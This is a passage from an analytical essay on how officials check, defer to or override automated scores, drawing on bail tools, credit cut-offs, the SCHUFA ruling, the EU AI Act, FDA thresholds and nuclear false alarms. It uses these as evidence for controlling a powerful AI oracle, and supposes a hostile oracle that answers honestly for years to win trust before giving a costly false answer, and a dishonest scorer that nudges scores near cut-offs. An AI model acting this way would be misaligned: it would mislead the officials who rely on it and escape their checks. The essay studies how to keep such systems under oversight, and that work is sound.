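People can do worse than random when they choose which recommendations to override. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and miss its errors, even when the information needed to spot them is available. As Lee and colleagues report, Sele and Chugunova found in 2024 that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If a monitor changes 20% of 900 sound recommendations and 5% of 100 bad ones, the monitor looks diligent after intervening 185 times, but has let 95 of the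 bad recommendations through.

Child-protection hotlines provide contrary evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and others in which staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. In another study of hotline staff, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The staff's own judgement reduced the gap to 9%.

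In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened racial gaps. Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Virginia's judges also differed widely in whether they followed their tool, according to research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023).

The hotline staff could draw on details of the call that the score left out, which probably helped them notice when the score was wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for this. Manchanda and colleagues studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for simple rules that would reproduce each magistrate's choices. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions fitted none of the rules that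 reproduced their choices well. All the unexplained decisions they sampled involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or some detail of the case that the database didn't record.

An official who has facts the machine lacks can catch errors that no examination of the machine's answer would reveal. But short rules based on recorded facts reproduced most of the magistrates' decisions, so in those cases the magistrates apparently used little that an algorithm couldn't have used too. Magistrates also often disagreed with one another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, different magistrates reached the same result only about 55% of the time.

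### What makes officials more likely to defer

Kentucky gives the clearest evidence about any single condition, because the recommendation changed while the risk predictions stayed the same. Judges followed the recommendation more when it was set as the default. The other studies fit this pattern. Recommended actions changed judges' decisions by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, while a number alone changed admissions officers' decisions by less than about one. But the admissions officers accepted very few people whatever the score, which left less room for an effect.

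Officials are probably more likely to follow a recommendation if they must justify departing from it. In Albright's model, a judge who departs from a recommendation bears more of the blame if things go wrong than a judge who never received one. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk tool is unlikely to change policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring it. Someone worried about a dangerous oracle could therefore make sure that officials who reject its answers don't have to explain themselves more than officials who accept them.

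Time pressure also tends to keep people close to the number they see, although the evidence for this comes mainly from laboratories. Lee and colleagues expected that a strong effect would have shown up in their results, because the admissions officers were handling a growing number of applications. But an admissions office has weeks to reconsider, while an officer who receives a missile warning may have only minutes.

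The machine's accuracy may matter more than any of these, and the court studies are a poor guide to a powerful oracle because the tools they examine are not very accurate. Researchers often rate risk tools by the chance that someone who went on to reoffend had a higher score than someone who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. In Virginia, risk scores explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to worse bail decisions than the Dane County judge made.

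Judges who paid little attention to these tools were therefore behaving sensibly. Their independence may have had more to do with the tools than with the judges, and it gives little reason to expect that they would resist an oracle that had been right for years. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss gains less from checking a subordinate who is better informed, so we should expect officials to check a better oracle less.

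Some evidence suggests that people do respond to quality in this way. Raji and Liu cite research on hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The research found that even a few bad predictions could lead clinicians to tire of the alerts. In an experiment described in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, especially if they were experienced. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from a worse AI because it keeps people paying attention.

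An oracle's good record could therefore weaken the protection that officials provide. Suppose a hostile oracle answers honestly for several years, and the regulator goes from following one in five of its answers to following nine in ten. A single false "yes" about a useless drug would then cause an average loss of 0.9B instead of 0.2B, even though neither the oracle's bandwidth nor the regulator's formal powers had changed.

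An institution can also take the choice away from its officials. Albright places decision systems on a spectrum, from officials who get no algorithmic information, to those who get predictions, to those who get recommendations, to rules that turn the algorithm's output directly into a decision. Some lenders are close to that last point because they use a hard cut-off on a credit score, so their decisions follow the score 100% of the time by design.

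## Rules in credit and drug approval that turn a number into a decision

A lender with a hard cut-off decides in advance which scores it will accept. Most US mortgage lenders use the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to repay. That range has 551 values, so a score carries at most about nine bits of information. A lender that refuses everyone below 620 and accepts everyone else uses at most one bit.

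With a cut-off of 620, a small change in score affects the decision only for applicants near the cut-off. Algorithmic sensitivity is 1 for an applicant whose score moves from 619 to 620 and 0 for one whose score moves from 700 to 750. If 0.2% of applicants have each score near the cut-off, a fault that takes five points off everyone will make the lender wrongly refuse 1% of applicants and won't change its decision on the other 99%. A dishonest scorer could do the same damage less noticeably by taking a few points off only the applicants just above the cut-off.

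A cut-off score can be a sensible way to apply a decision threshold. Suppose a lender earns $2,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $38,000 on one that defaults. It should lend if the probability of repayment is above 38,000/(38,000 + 2,000), or 0.95, and it can look up the score at which 95% of past borrowers repaid. That score will change with house prices and the lender's costs, but a cut-off written into a contract or a computer system tends to stay the same.

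The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces the 620 credit score cut-off to research released in the 1990s by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They found that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of defaults. This doesn't show that 620 was the right cut-off, because the share depends on how many borrowers have low scores as well as on how risky each of them is.

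### What happened at a score of 620

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders sold their mortgages to investors, who held them in large pools, a practice called securitisation. A lender that expects to sell a loan loses little if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check the borrower carefully. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used the 620 line to test whether lenders had become careless.

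They compared loans to borrowers with credit scores on either side of 620, as Stevenson and Doleac did with offenders around a cutoff in Virginia. The line mattered because investors, by a rule of thumb, were more willing to buy loans to borrowers at or above that score.

Among loans made with little proof of income, about twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. Among the ones that lenders had sold, loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than loans just below. Since a higher score should mean fewer defaults, Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers just above 620 less carefully because their loans were easier to sell.

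The effect appeared only in loans that depended on soft information about the borrower, where checking could have made a difference. For example, a lender might learn from a conversation that an applicant's job is about to end, but an investor who sees only a score of 621 can't know whether the lender asked.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this reading, arguing that lenders could have adopted the cut-off for their own purposes, because careful checks cost money and are worth more for riskier borrowers. Suppose a check costs $300 and exposes one in ten of the borrowers who would default, and each default costs the lender $50,000. The check pays for itself if the chance of default is above 6%, since 0.06 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $300. If that chance falls smoothly as scores rise and reaches 6% at 620, the lender will check everyone below 620 and nobody above it. About 5.4% of the loans just below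 620 will then default, compared with 6% of those just above, a relative difference of 11% that would appear even if the lender kept every loan.

Bubb and Kaufman's main evidence was that, in a sample of loans that Fannie and Freddie could buy, the number of mortgages and the default rate both jumped at a credit score of 620, but the share that lenders sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that this sample wrongly pooled loans bought by Fannie and Freddie with loans bought by private investors, and that investors used the 620 rule only for loans with little documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then looked at prime and subprime mortgages, including ones that banks had kept, and again found that securitisation affected screening for subprime loans with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took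 to sell them.

The dispute affects how much of the crisis can be attributed to securitisation, but on either account lenders scrutinised people just above 620 less than people just below it. The cut-off therefore affected how much lenders found out about applicants as well as whom they accepted. Similarly, if a regulator approved every drug to which an oracle gave a probability above 0.9, its staff would have little reason to investigate a drug scored 0.91, and so would be less likely to notice if the score was wrong.

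### When a score counts as a decision

A company that supplies credit scores can argue that it makes no decisions, since lenders are free to ignore the scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this in a case that reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

A lender refused a man credit because of his SCHUFA score. He asked SCHUFA to erase data about him and to explain how it calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene, so he went to court. The court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

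The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. The article applies if there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing credit affects a person significantly, and a computer produced the score, so the open question was whether producing a score counts as a decision.

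In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had told the CJEU that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in the law, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score.

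The judgment doesn't ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions if the person consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if national law authorises them and protects the people affected. The case went back to the German court to establish whether German law contained a suitable exception (Heuking, *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring*, 2023).

The CJEU's test concerns how heavily a lender relies on a score. As in Dane County, that is not the same as how many decisions the score changes. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores might have refused 90 of them without the score because of their incomes and debts, or it might have refused only 20. Finding out would take an experiment, which a person who has just been refused a loan can't be expected to run.

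The CJEU returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had used to reach its result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

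This makes it harder to protect people by shortening an oracle's answers. An oracle that could answer only "refuse" would not show which facts had counted against the applicant. Its operators could ask further questions, such as whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned €5,000 more, but each answer would add to the total information the oracle sends.

### A rating that triggered a contract

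Rating agencies also grade companies on how likely they are to pay their debts. Their scales have about twenty grades, so a rating carries little more than four bits. Some contracts use these grades as triggers, so that a downgrade entitles the other side to money or lets it end the contract.

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold protection against losses on mortgage-backed securities through its AIG Financial Products unit. Many of the contracts required AIG to provide collateral, meaning cash or securities that guarantee payment, if the protected securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. The two sides had agreed in advance how far the rating had to fall, so nobody needed to judge then whether AIG was still likely to pay.

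On 15 September 2008, S&P cut AIG's rating by three grades, and Moody's and Fitch each cut it by two. AIG reported in its 2008 accounts that the downgrades left AIG Financial Products needing more than $20 billion at short notice, for collateral and for payments on contracts that the other side could now end. AIG couldn't raise the money. The next day, the Federal Reserve authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, on terms that gave the US government a 79.9% stake in the company.

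AIG was already short of cash before the downgrades. Its mortgage-related contracts had led to earlier demands for collateral, and firms that had borrowed securities from it were returning them and asking for their money back. The $85 billion therefore reflects more than the effect of the downgrades. The $20 billion is a better guide to that effect, although AIG estimated it in the middle of a crisis.

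A rating trigger can also make a rating self-fulfilling, like the supervisor's forecast about the bank. A company that has $15 billion in cash and owes $10 billion this month will pay its debts if the agency doesn't change its rating, but it will fail if a downgrade lets its trading partners demand another $20 billion.

The trading partners can still choose to wait, because a trigger usually lets them demand collateral without requiring them to. But each of them does better by demanding it before the cash runs out, even if they would all do better by waiting, so few of them can safely wait.

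A company could reduce the damage from a small error by negotiating more gradual triggers. If it had to provide $4 billion at each of five grades, instead of $20 billion at one, a mistaken one-grade cut would cost at most $4 billion. A three-grade cut would still cost $12 billion.

### How a trial becomes a yes or no

A drug trial also produces a number that people compare with a cut-off. US law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations but does not specify the number. The FDA has used a statistical convention to help interpret that requirement.

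Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 300 of the placebo group recover. If 341 patients recover on the drug, the difference is 4.1 percentage points. Statisticians divide this difference by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance if they repeated the trial. The standard error here is about 2.09 points, so the result is 1.965. This is just above the usual critical value of 1.960, so the trial succeeds. If 340 patients recover on the drug instead, the result is 1.917 and the trial fails.

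A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of producing a test statistic above 1.960. Montazerhodjat and Lo criticised this convention for ignoring the severity of the disease. Researchers usually express the threshold as a P-value below 0.05. The P-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the drug does nothing. Half of the 5% therefore covers cases in which a useless drug appears to do harm.

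The threshold limits how many useless drugs pass, but it doesn't give the probability that a passing drug works. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects nine out of ten drugs that work. About 90 working drugs will pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so 80% of the drugs that pass will work. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, the figure would be 97%. The same trial result should therefore make a regulator less confident about a drug from a field where most drugs fail.

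If drugs in the first example had to pass two trials, about 81 working drugs would get through and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. This is why the FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one, together with confirmatory evidence.

Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that the drug helps patients much. With 1,000 patients in each group, a drug needed an advantage of about 4.1 percentage points to pass, but with 100,000, 0.4 points would be enough. A company can therefore get a drug with a smaller effect past the same threshold by paying for a larger trial.

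FDA officials have more freedom than a loan officer who must follow a fixed cut-off score. They can refuse a drug that passed its trials if it is too dangerous, if the benefit is too small to matter, or if the company ran the trials badly. They can approve a drug on weaker evidence when patients have no alternative. They can also restrict who may take the drug or require further trials after approval, so a "yes" can come with different conditions.

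Before a senior FDA official signs the decision, staff physicians and statisticians write separate reviews that inform it, and they may disagree. For difficult cases, the FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA usually follows these votes but doesn't have to.

### The approval of aducanumab

Officials departed far from the usual threshold in the case of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with nearly identical designs and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later analysed a larger set of data from them. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo (P = 0.012). In the other, the high dose didn't help (P = 0.83). The 22% was a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, which some doctors thought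 too small for patients to notice.

In November 2020, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, given everything else the members had seen. Ten of the eleven members voted no and the other was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer also opposed approval, but its clinical reviewers took a more favourable view.

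In June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through a different route, accelerated approval. For serious diseases, this route allows officials to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Both trials had given strong evidence that aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, but the evidence that it slowed the disease was doubtful. The dispute therefore moved to whether removing plaque was likely to help patients.

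No existing drug slowed the disease, so supporters of the approval could argue that wrongly refusing this one might have harmed many patients. That would make C2 high, which lowers the decision threshold. Critics replied that other drugs had removed plaque without helping patients. About four in ten patients on the high dose also had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though many had no symptoms. Three members of the committee resigned in protest.

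The people writing a mechanical rule would still have had to judge how many successful trials to require, but they would have done so in advance, without knowing about aducanumab. The FDA would have refused the drug under a rule requiring two successful trials and approved it under a rule requiring one.

The FDA's approval also had less effect than Biogen had hoped. The company initially charged about $56,000 a year for the drug. Most people with Alzheimer's in the US rely on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, and in 2022 Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug. Medicare's officials had looked at the evidence themselves, so their decision limited the effect of the FDA's. A regulator's approval has much more effect when insurers automatically pay for every approved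 drug.

### The FDA's test for evidence from AI

Drug companies now use AI models to produce some of the evidence they submit. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes how they should show that such a model is credible. A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk, plans how to establish its credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

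The FDA defines model risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to the answer relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. The company rates each factor separately, and the risk rises with either.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so patients in earlier trials had to stay in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk patients, who can go home. The model's output alone will determine whether a patient stays, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a patient sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from a hospital. The FDA therefore rates the model as high-risk, although its output for each patient is only one bit, "low risk"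 or "high risk".

In the other example, a factory uses an AI model to check from images whether each vial holds the right amount of an injectable drug. The wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff separately measure the contents of a sample of vials from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

The sample is much better at catching a model that fails often than one that fails rarely. Suppose staff measure 20 vials from each batch. If the model has passed a batch in which 10% of vials are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is 18%.

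The two factors resemble algorithmic sensitivity and the value of the decision, the two parts of the product AS × B. But the FDA combines them on a scale from low to high instead of multiplying them, so low influence and high consequence still give a medium risk. This is more cautious, which makes sense if nobody is sure that the influence is low.

The FDA may ask for little information about a low-risk model, but it asks for more as the risk rises, and for a high-risk model this may include the architecture, the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces).

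The FDA issued the framework for comment in January 2025, and the agency's page still labels it a draft that is not for implementation and contains only non-binding recommendations. The framework covers AI used to produce evidence about safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. In January 2026, the FDA also published ten general principles for using AI in drug development, which its officials wrote with the European Medicines Agency, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

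### The EU's test of material influence

The EU's AI Act regulates most strictly the systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class because its intended use is listed in the law's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services such as credit. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

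Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a preparatory task.

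The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents into folders or flags incomplete forms may be exempt, but software that scores documents or marks them as more or less useful probably isn't. Preparatory software may tell an official which laws apply, but if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission regards its role as decisive.

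A system doesn't qualify for the exemption just because a person stays in charge. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Wisconsin's supreme court reasoned in nearly the opposite way when it allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion.

Sixteen arbitration institutions, whose members administer private legal disputes, wrote to the Commission in July 2026 to object that its draft went too far. They warned that it could regulate the wrong people and obscure who was accountable for a decision made with the help of AI.

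The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so a system that scores people for loans or mortgages doesn't qualify even if a bank employee makes the final decision. This holds whether the score is a number, a ranking or a label. It also holds when the agency that produces the score doesn't make the lending decision, and the CJEU took the same approach in SCHUFA.

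The Commission also tries to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. If the combined output of several AI systems materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, even if each would be exempt alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke faced a similar problem with two oracles whose short answers became dangerous only when combined.

But the supplier first assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, and market regulators can review that assessment. The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still describes them as a draft. Only the CJEU can interpret the law authoritatively.

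The obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a system already on the market before its date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A bank could therefore keep using an older scoring model for years without meeting the new requirements.

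### What the two tests measure and what they miss

Both tests come closer to measuring an output's influence on institutional decisions than its bandwidth. The FDA gave its highest risk rating to a model with a one-bit output, and the Commission treats a one-word credit label the same as a detailed score. The FDA rates the harm from a wrong decision for each question, while the EU's lawmakers settled it in advance with a list.

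A list is easier to enforce, but it leaves out some decisions with very high stakes. An oracle that told a regulator whether to approve a drug for ten million patients would fall outside all eight areas in Annex III. So would an AI system that produced credit ratings for large companies such as AIG, because the credit-scoring category covers only natural persons. The Commission gives the assessment of companies from their financial statements as an example of a use that isn't high-risk. A model that helped refuse someone a small loan would still have to meet the requirements.

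Another exception covers systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. They are outside the credit category even if a lender also uses their output to judge whether an applicant can repay. An applicant whom such a system wrongly flags could lose the loan, as could one with a low score.

Neither test measures how much a system changes decisions. The EU test depends on a system's intended role, so the admissions scores that Lee and colleagues studied would probably count as high-risk, although officers seem to have made little use of them. But the Commission's reading covers specific recommendations like Kentucky's, which a measure based on information would miss.

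A system's influence can also grow after the assessment, as a good record leads officials to trust it more. The AI Act requires companies to classify a system before they put it on the market, and drug companies rate a model's influence when they plan how to use it. The FDA recommends checking whether a model stays accurate as new data come in, but such checks wouldn't detect a change in how much officials rely on it.

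Neither risk rating depends on why a system gives wrong answers. The FDA says model risk is the possibility that an output leads to a bad decision, not a risk intrinsic to the model. A model that errs at random therefore gets the same rating as one that errs only in the most important cases. The information the FDA may request about high-risk models, such as the training data and loss function, overlaps with the evidence Bengio and colleagues would want from the developers of a disinterested predictor. FDA staff would use it mainly to judge whether the model is accurate and suits its task, but someone looking for a hidden incentive could start with the same documents.

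A score's influence is hardest to assess when it comes from uses that other people add later. The AI Act partly addresses this, because a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's obligations. But a bank can write a private contract that uses a score as a trigger without changing the score, the system that produces it or its stated purpose. The agencies that downgraded AIG, for example, had not written the contracts under which the downgrade led to a demand for more than $20 billion.

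## Whether a false military alarm is caught in time

Officers who receive a missile warning have minutes to respond, whereas AIG had about a day to find its $20 billion. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes and noted that one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner.

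The officers have to say whether an attack is under way, and the answer is almost always no. If a system raised the alarm at one check in 1,000, its output would carry about 0.01 bits per check on average. Yet a false alarm could lead a government to start a nuclear war by mistake, and a missed attack could destroy that government's forces on the ground.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The main US safeguard is to look for an attack using two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect infrared light from a burning rocket motor. Radars on the ground then track the missile, several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. Either can be wrong, but the same thing seldom causes errors in both.

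Suppose two sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm at any check. If their errors are independent, the chance that both give one at the same check is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. But if one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that affects both sensors, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

A shared cause of false alarms is most dangerous when officers don't know about it. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack at any check is 1 in 10,000, and that two sensors never miss one. If one sensor raises the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 9% before the other is checked. If both do, the chance is 99% if their errors are independent, but only about 50% if one false alarm in ten has a cause that sets off both sensors. An officer who wrongly assumed independence would be nearly certain of an attack when the chance was only about 50%.

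Requiring two sensors to detect an attack also means missing more real ones. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, a rule that requires both will miss about two in 100. The rule also takes more time, because commanders have to wait for the radars.

They can take some actions without waiting, since each action has its own decision threshold. If losing the bombers on the ground would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily, crews should start them when the probability of attack is above about 0.01%. If launching missiles by mistake would be nine times as bad as failing to launch under a real attack, the threshold for launching is 90%. A single alarm in the crisis example would justify starting the engines but not launching missiles.

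US procedures followed a similar logic. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, analysed the sensor data and sent its results to three other command posts. If anything looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

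Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 3,703 about routine matters. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed a mass Soviet attack. SAC ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

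According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD then alerted its interceptors and launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says missile crews also went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating.

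Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary at the time. NORAD officers replied that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display.

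Four months of tests didn't establish how the failure happened. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote to the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

The two-sensor calculation doesn't cover this kind of fault, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. A simulation can imitate the reports that every kind of sensor would send during an attack, so the screens could have shown satellites and radars in perfect agreement. Officers caught the error by checking the sensors directly.

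Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was a minute from telephoning him when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no missiles. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

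The false alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", although Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had warned his colleagues that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles and the screen at a backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared after about six seconds, and nobody called a conference.

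Six days later, on 3 June, the false numbers reappeared and stayed on the displays longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the early hours of that day from declassified documents, which disagree on some details. The table lists the events by minutes since the first false display.

| Minute | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
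| 2 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC tells crews to shut down the engines but stay in the aircraft |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
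| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues a formal "NO" |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

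SAC could check the claim about submarine-launched missiles itself, because satellites and one type of radar sent data on those missiles directly to all four posts. It depended on NORAD to analyze data from the radars that watched for land-based missiles. But NORAD couldn't see what its own equipment was sending to the other posts.

The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip worth less than 50 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

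On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false numbers appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD formally answered "NO" within four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the president's command aircraft did not move this time.

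As part of the repairs, NORAD stopped sending test messages in the format of an attack report and installed a screen that showed what it was transmitting. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. SAC changed the rule so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors.

### Petrov's five missiles

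On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and satellites might extend this to 30. Waiting for the radars would therefore use up all the extra time the satellites provided.

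Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and the system reported that a missile had left the United States. Four more reports followed. Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite were in line that night, so the clouds could have reflected enough light to look as bright to the sensors as a rocket's exhaust.

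Petrov had no proof that the warning was false. He doubted the new technology, and because he had learned to expect any American attack to be massive, he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Chatham House writes that he reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. The radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

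To put his reasoning in numbers, take the crisis example again, in which an alarm from a single sensor means a 9% chance of attack. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, and the chance falls to about 0.2%.

The National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, which shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. This made the false alarm harder to catch, because the warning of five missiles would have been more convincing to someone who already expected an attack.

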